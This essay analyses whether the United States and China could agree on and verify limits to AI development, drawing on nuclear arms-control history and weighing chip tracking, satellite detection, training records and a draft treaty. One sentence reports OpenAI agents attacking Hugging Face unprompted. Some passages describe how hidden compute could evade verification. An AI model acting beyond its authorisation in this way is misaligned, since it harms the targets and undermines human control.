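Coe and Vaynman test this idea on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies could count them and no country had to admit inspectors. But a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so enforcing a limit on aircraft would have required close supervision. Britain refused such supervision partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons it had, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

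Cold War talks in 1964 about freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The INF Treaty covered missiles that were small and mobile, so it needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting them go anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At a Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

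Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors would learn how his bodyguards protected him and tell people plotting to overthrow him. The fear was realistic, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

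If China refused to let inspectors into its data centres, Americans would be tempted to draw the same conclusion. They could be right, but China would also have innocent reasons to refuse, since the same buildings might hold military work or trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worst in closed states where the government conceals a lot and the military runs the relevant sites. Civilian companies run most Chinese AI data centres, so the problem should be somewhat less severe there.

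The model implies that two countries would always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, which seems too strong. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be willing to bargain, and that each wants the best terms for itself. Reagan's refusal to join Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing had more to do with American plans for new weapons than with the risks of inspection.

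### China's own record

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but China kept testing for almost four more years. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, counts 45 Chinese tests between 1964 and 1996. China announced its halt on 29 July 1996, when it had finished its last series and negotiations on a complete test ban were nearly over. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then, so China accepted a ban that left it with much less testing experience, but only after it had done the tests it most wanted.

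China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) describes China's thirty years without a nuclear test as proof of its restraint and reliability. But in February 2026 the American government accused China of carrying out a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and trying to disguise it. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, which Trump had said it would do.

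Nobody outside the two governments has been able to settle the matter. The organisation that monitors the test ban detected two tiny seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. It said that its network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that these events were far too small for it to determine their cause (CTBTO, 2026). Inspectors could visit a suspicious site if the treaty were in force, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The two governments may have discussed visiting each other's sites. CNN reported in October that China had proposed visits to nuclear laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026).

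China has joined most of the main treaties, usually late. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, the NPT in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The NPT lets China keep its nuclear weapons, and the other two treaties ban weapons that it says it does not have, so it has had to give up little. It also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but nobody can verify what a government would do in a war.

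China has been much less willing to limit its nuclear arsenal. When the first Trump administration pressed it to join talks with Russia on warheads, it refused, saying the two larger powers had to make deep cuts first. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

China's nuclear arsenal has almost doubled, from 320 warheads in 2020 to about 620 in January 2026, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, according to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026), and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by about 2030. That would still be far fewer than the United States or Russia has. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World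 nuclear forces* (2026) that the nine nuclear powers have 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, so China's share is about 6%.

China's position may have softened a little. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons, which sounds like the same demand. Feng's *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (2026) argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks to win concessions and does not intend to change its nuclear plans.

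In *The 700 Club*, the nuclear weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis (2026) proposes a modest next step. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to keep no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers in service for as long as the other two do. The United States had 659 when it last reported and Russia had 540, and Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it fills every silo. No country would have to destroy any weapons, and the three could count missiles and bombers by satellite. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this avoids the inspection problem. The limit would not stop China from adding warheads, but Lewis mainly wants to allow time for talks.

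China's behaviour suggests that it would resist an AI agreement that froze the American lead. It might be more open to a rule that bound both sides equally, such as a ban on a particular dangerous practice, especially if it could first reach a level of capability it cared about. American negotiators have often sought an advantage from arms control too. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated limits on missile defence. Chinese officials will therefore often be right to suspect that an American proposal serves American interests, but the Soviet Union still signed agreements that served both sides' interests.

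### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Scrapping missiles saves a government money, whereas holding back AI means giving up products that businesses want to buy and overcoming the objections of rich companies and their investors. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit ordinary chemical factories. Companies accepted these inspections because the convention bans certain weapons and leaves most of the industry alone. But in 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its companies' secrets. Safety tests and rules against specific uses of AI would resemble the chemical convention, while a general pause would restrict the industry much more.

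AI also has military and civilian uses that are hard to separate. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the effect on arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Both factors make arms control difficult for AI, much as they did for aircraft in the 1920s. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could have avoided the problem of distinguishing tractors from tanks by banning all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but absurdly expensive. A limit on all large AI training runs would also remove the need to separate military from civilian uses, and it would cost less because existing models would stay in use.

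Speed may be the most important difference between AI and past arms control. The INF Treaty took about seven years to negotiate, with a long interruption, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. The American lead in AI was about five months in July. If AI research speeds up, a country could also cheat faster, and in Coe and Vaynman's model the other side would then need to see more. Parallel announcements like those of 1991, perhaps with a treaty to follow, would suit AI better than a long negotiation, but the 1991 announcements covered weapons that both sides were happy to give up.

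Some differences between AI and earlier weapons make restraint easier. A nuclear warhead does nothing until someone decides to use it, whereas an advanced AI system could harm the country that built it without anyone ordering an attack. A government that believed this would have a reason to be careful even if its rival was not. Large AI projects are also harder to hide than a biological laboratory. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons work in institutes that also did medical research, but China would struggle to build a frontier data centre without anyone noticing its power supply.

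The choice of cases can also bias the conclusion. Governments tend to offer restraint when a weapon is of little use to them. Nixon gave up weapons his generals did not want, Bush withdrew weapons with few targets left, and Gorbachev stopped testing just after a busy series. Successes like these may overstate the chance that a rival would follow when both sides think the technology is decisive. Historians also know only about the cheating that somebody discovered, so compliance may look better than it was.

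Other biases point the opposite way, making restraint look rarer than it was. Arms races and broken treaties leave behind weapons, scandals and archives, while a weapon that nobody built gets little attention, so most lists probably omit cases of quiet mutual restraint. A study of only the superpowers also leaves out countries such as Sweden, which considered building nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s and then decided not to.

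The cases are too few and too different to calculate how often a rival reciprocates. Rivals sometimes do, as the Soviet Union did in 1991 and as all three nuclear powers did when they stopped testing in 1958. But in none of these cases did a country give up a weapon it considered decisive while its main rival was still free to build it. Truman had the chance to do so in 1950 but decided not to take the risk.

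## Could the United States and China agree on limits and check them?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. They had not agreed to limit how capable either country's models become. Such a limit would need verification. Possible methods range from satellite images, which already work, to records of what each chip has computed, which are still at the research stage.

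### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, under President Biden, the two governments recognised that they should hold formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

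In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American government changed.

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

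In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first AI dialogue, presumably counting from the May agreement. On 24 September, a few hours before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Later that day, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

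The summit produced the first written commitments on AI of Trump's second term. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue was to meet again by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. Both governments announced the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

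Trump played down the idea of cooperation almost immediately. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi to govern AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

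The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which reproduces a Xinhua account, reports that Xi asked for more coordination to guard against AI's security risks, and that Trump listed super intelligence with farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

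Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this covered "any military decisions", then spoke only of "major" operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Ng expects the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

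### What these promises are worth

The dialogue and the incident channel are written down. The agreement about military decisions rests on Bessent's remarks, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it. The plan to exchange testing methods also rests on his remarks, from a speech that month. None of these promises is legally binding or comes with inspections or a penalty for breaking it.

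A promise to keep humans in control of weapons would be especially hard to check. Inspectors might find that a missile system waits for an officer's approval, but the army could change the software the day after they left. Both countries have a reason to keep the promise anyway, since neither wants a program to start a war by mistake. But the promise would not slow the development of AI.

The incident channel could still be useful. AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese scholar who worries that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without being told to show how this might happen. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have wanted to know quickly whether the US government had ordered it.

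Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for malfunctions, loss of control, theft and attacks by criminals or terrorists. Officials would use it for routine exchanges so that it would work in an emergency. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* similarly recommends regular meetings on a narrow subject, modelled on the talks about safety at sea that the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998.

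According to China-US Focus, a hotline is unlikely to help because earlier crisis channels between the two countries have worked badly. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline also only carries messages, so neither side could use it to check what the other is building.

Amodei proposed a different order of steps to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, probably because these require neither side to give anything up. The Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic"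 and would rather begin with technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. Such exchanges could at least give the two countries' engineers practice working together before anyone asks them to design inspections.

### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so most verification plans begin with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such plans and concludes that inspectors would have to track new chips, find any existing ones that a country had hidden, and make sure that nobody used the declared ones for forbidden work.

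To track new chips, inspectors would record each one in a register at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. They could later visit the data centre and check the serial numbers against the register to see whether any chips had gone missing on the way. Inspectors could cover most of the world's production at a small number of sites, but they would also need access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei.

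The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Companies have bought about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a thorough search could trace many of the rest. That would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 each. Smuggling makes the count harder because smugglers falsify the records that inspectors would use.

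*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which it describes as difficult. No international register of chips exists, but manufacturers already have much of the information for one in their sales records. However, a register would reveal how much compute each company and government agency had, and armies would want to keep theirs secret.

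### Finding data centres from outside

A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. Its cooling equipment makes it recognisable in satellite images, because the building may cover only 2,000 square metres and few buildings of that size have a row of large cooling towers. When Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested an automatic classifier on satellite images, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

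A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside of a building, and a country can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

Electricity records could also help investigators find data centres, which use power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most offices. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants have a similar pattern, so investigators would need other evidence to tell them apart. This would be manageable for large sites, because an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world use more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than a tenth of a megawatt.

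Satellites can be used now without anyone's permission, and they reveal little that governments do not already collect about each other. Power records are less dependable because the inspected country's own utilities would have to supply them. Officials in Fuzhou falsified power statistics for years to hide a cryptocurrency mine. A data centre with its own power plant might not appear in a utility's records.

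These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could put one inside a large factory or underground. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Their figure for what satellites can find relies on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

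### Inspectors and records of computation

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure the machines' power use and the amount of data moving between them. They could also ask to visit a suspicious building at short notice. Data traffic helps distinguish training from ordinary use because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train one large model, whereas a small group of chips can answer customers' questions without exchanging data with the rest. Limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips could therefore prevent large training runs while still permitting ordinary use.

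Training is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, however. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which looks a lot like answering customers. Developers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections. Inspectors who measured only network traffic could miss some training. To rule it out, they would need to know what the chips had computed.

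Researchers have proposed checking this with a training record, in a process that would work roughly as follows:

1. While a model trains, the chips regularly save a fingerprint of its current weights.
2. The developer later gives inspectors a full account of the run, including the data, the code and the saved versions of the model.
3. The inspectors pick some short segments at random and run them again on hardware they trust.
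4. They check that each segment leads from one saved version to the next, and that the whole account covers all the time the chips were in use.

A small sample would be enough to catch a careless cheat. If 1% of the segments were false, rerunning 300 would reveal at least one false segment about 95% of the time. But chips often produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors would have to accept near matches, which a clever cheat might exploit. The method also cannot catch work done on chips inspectors do not know about.

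Training records would expose a company's weights, data and methods, which are its most valuable secrets, so it would resist giving them to any inspector, let alone one from a rival country. Some proposals would use cryptography to prove that a record is accurate without revealing its contents, or build the checks into the chips. These methods are not ready, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists several that need research early if governments are to have them later. It also warns that very capable AI could help cheats defeat whatever checks inspectors rely on.

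Human inspectors with cameras and power meters could start much sooner, though no international inspectorate exists and neither government has offered access. They could most easily confirm that a machine is switched off, which takes little more than a power meter and a seal. This check reveals nothing about what the machine would otherwise be doing, but the owner loses the use of the chips.

### Whistleblowers

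Employees may know about a secret project that satellites and meters would not detect. Five of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers, and some would have inspectors interview researchers or track where they work. If fifty well-known engineers suddenly moved to an unknown institute, for example, that would be a sign of a secret project.

Whistleblowers are least useful where the other methods are also weak. A small site has fewer employees who could report it. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project would risk a long prison sentence, whatever protections a treaty included. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a senior scientist defected. The United States could protect its own whistleblowers with a new law, but Beijing would then learn more about American projects than Washington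 learned about Chinese ones.

Using several methods together makes a hidden site more likely to be found. If satellite images had a 60% chance of exposing it and employees had a 50% chance, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of them would, as long as the two chances were independent. They may not be, because a state that can build a data centre underground can probably also choose loyal staff and falsify its electricity records.

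### A draft treaty in detail

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows how these methods might fit together. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published it in November 2025. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. They would try to bring in almost every other country, because a pause by the two alone would last only until someone else caught up, perhaps a couple of years later.

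The treaty would limit how many calculations developers may use to train a model. They would need no permission below 10²² calculations, but would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

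Anyone with more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips at first. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips, using supply records, satellite images, electricity data, informants and surprise inspections.

The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and his colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think that better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on training. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough to interview. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method could be a sign of secret research.

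If a country refused to join, members would stop selling it AI chips and the machines to make them. If anyone tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

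The table below shows why the treaty sets such a low limit on unmonitored chips. It lists how long a hidden cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ calculations, where the treaty's ban begins, and 10²⁷, the limit in two of the other proposals. It assumes the chips each run at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, half their maximum 8-bit speed.

| Hidden H100 equivalents | Power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
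|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 4 months |

Satellites cannot reliably detect clusters of fewer than about 10,000 chips, yet even 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit in less than two weeks. Governments would have to rely on chip records and informants to find these smaller clusters, and they could not fully verify compliance. A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be much easier to verify, because only a very large hidden site could exceed it quickly enough to be useful. But it would also allow far more dangerous models.

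A country could also break the treaty openly. If it expelled the inspectors and used a million declared chips together, it could in theory do 10²⁷ calculations in 12 days. A real project would take longer because the chips would be at different sites and engineers would need time to prepare. Even so, other countries might have only weeks to respond, and sanctions rarely work that fast. Destroying the chips would give other countries much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, according to the draft, but the draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

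Scher and his colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments might abuse their new powers to monitor computing and researchers. They accept that neither government currently wants such a treaty, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and small steps to build trust. The September incident channel would fit an early stage, though it falls far short of allowing foreign inspectors into American and Chinese data centres.

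The draft may already need revision. It was meant to stop AI development before models could do much of the research themselves. It warns that once they can, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. A company forbidden to train a larger model could still use thousands of copies of its current one to develop better algorithms. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that models can already do this much of the research or soon will.

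### Better methods make cheating easier

According to the research that the draft treaty relies on, developers need only about a third as many calculations each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability. A fixed limit would therefore allow stronger models every year. A limit of 10²⁴ calculations set in November 2025 would by now allow a model that would have needed about three times as many when the draft came out.

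Verification also becomes harder. Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 100,000 chips. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, the same project will take about 33,000 chips next year, 11,000 the year after, and fewer than 4,000 in three years. After a little over two years, it would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Newer chips would shorten that time by doing the same work with less power. If AI researchers raised the yearly improvement to ninefold, the project would become too small to find reliably in about one year.

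Averages can also hide sudden jumps. The transformer cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Another discovery on that scale could make a well-designed limit useless before inspectors noticed.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor more chips and more people, and eventually ordinary computers. Or they could restrict the research, as the draft proposes. A ban would be hard to enforce because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, although they usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works for the biggest models. Restrictions would probably slow the improvement without stopping it.

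Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible, while tracking new chips and watching declared ones should remain feasible for longer. If they are right, the most urgent step is to start a register of chips, because every year without one adds millions that somebody would later have to find. A register would be useful even before the two governments decide what to limit.

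### Should the West pause first?

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before it has a deal, partly because such a sacrifice would show China that it is serious. A pause would also stop the models from getting more dangerous during negotiations, which could take years.

Trump thinks the leader gains nothing by opening up. Anthropic, too, would rather negotiate with a large lead. There is a sound argument for this. An American pause is one of the most valuable things Washington could offer, and if it paused before reaching a deal, Beijing would have little reason to make concessions in return. Chinese companies would also catch up during the pause, so Beijing could prolong the talks, and each month of delay would improve its position if they failed.

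Some people in China already see American interest in an agreement as weakness. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. A pause with nothing in return might strengthen that impression.

But a large lead can prevent a deal. China's record on nuclear weapons suggests that it would reject a treaty that froze its AI companies in second place. It might find a freeze more acceptable if the two countries were nearly level. Washington would still have other things to trade during a pause, such as access to rented computing power. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

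A pause would probably help the talks if China's leaders mainly fear losing control of AI, and hurt the talks if they mainly want to catch up. The public evidence is too weak to show which is true, so the United States would be unwise to risk its whole lead on either answer.

A pause with a time limit would risk less. The United States could stop training more capable models for 90 days, and extend the pause only if China stopped too and began admitting inspectors. Even if Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the pause would use up about three months of a five-month lead. Beijing could not gain more by prolonging the talks, because the pause would end after 90 days unless it cooperated. Kennedy's successful offer on nuclear testing in 1963 was conditional in the same way.

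However, Beijing would have to be able to verify the pause. Kennedy's promise was easy to check because a nuclear test in the atmosphere leaves fallout that other countries can detect. A training run leaves no such trace, and a data centre that has stopped training looks the same from outside as one that has not. Chinese officials have little reason to accept an American company's account of its own work, such as Anthropic's account of its six-week delay.

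The United States could partly address this by switching off some chips in a few large data centres and letting Chinese inspectors confirm it with power meters. This would protect the companies' secrets and give both countries practice with inspections. It would not prove that the United States had stopped training elsewhere, but it would be more convincing than a speech. If China refused to do the same at a few of its own sites, the United States would learn something about China's intentions while giving up little.
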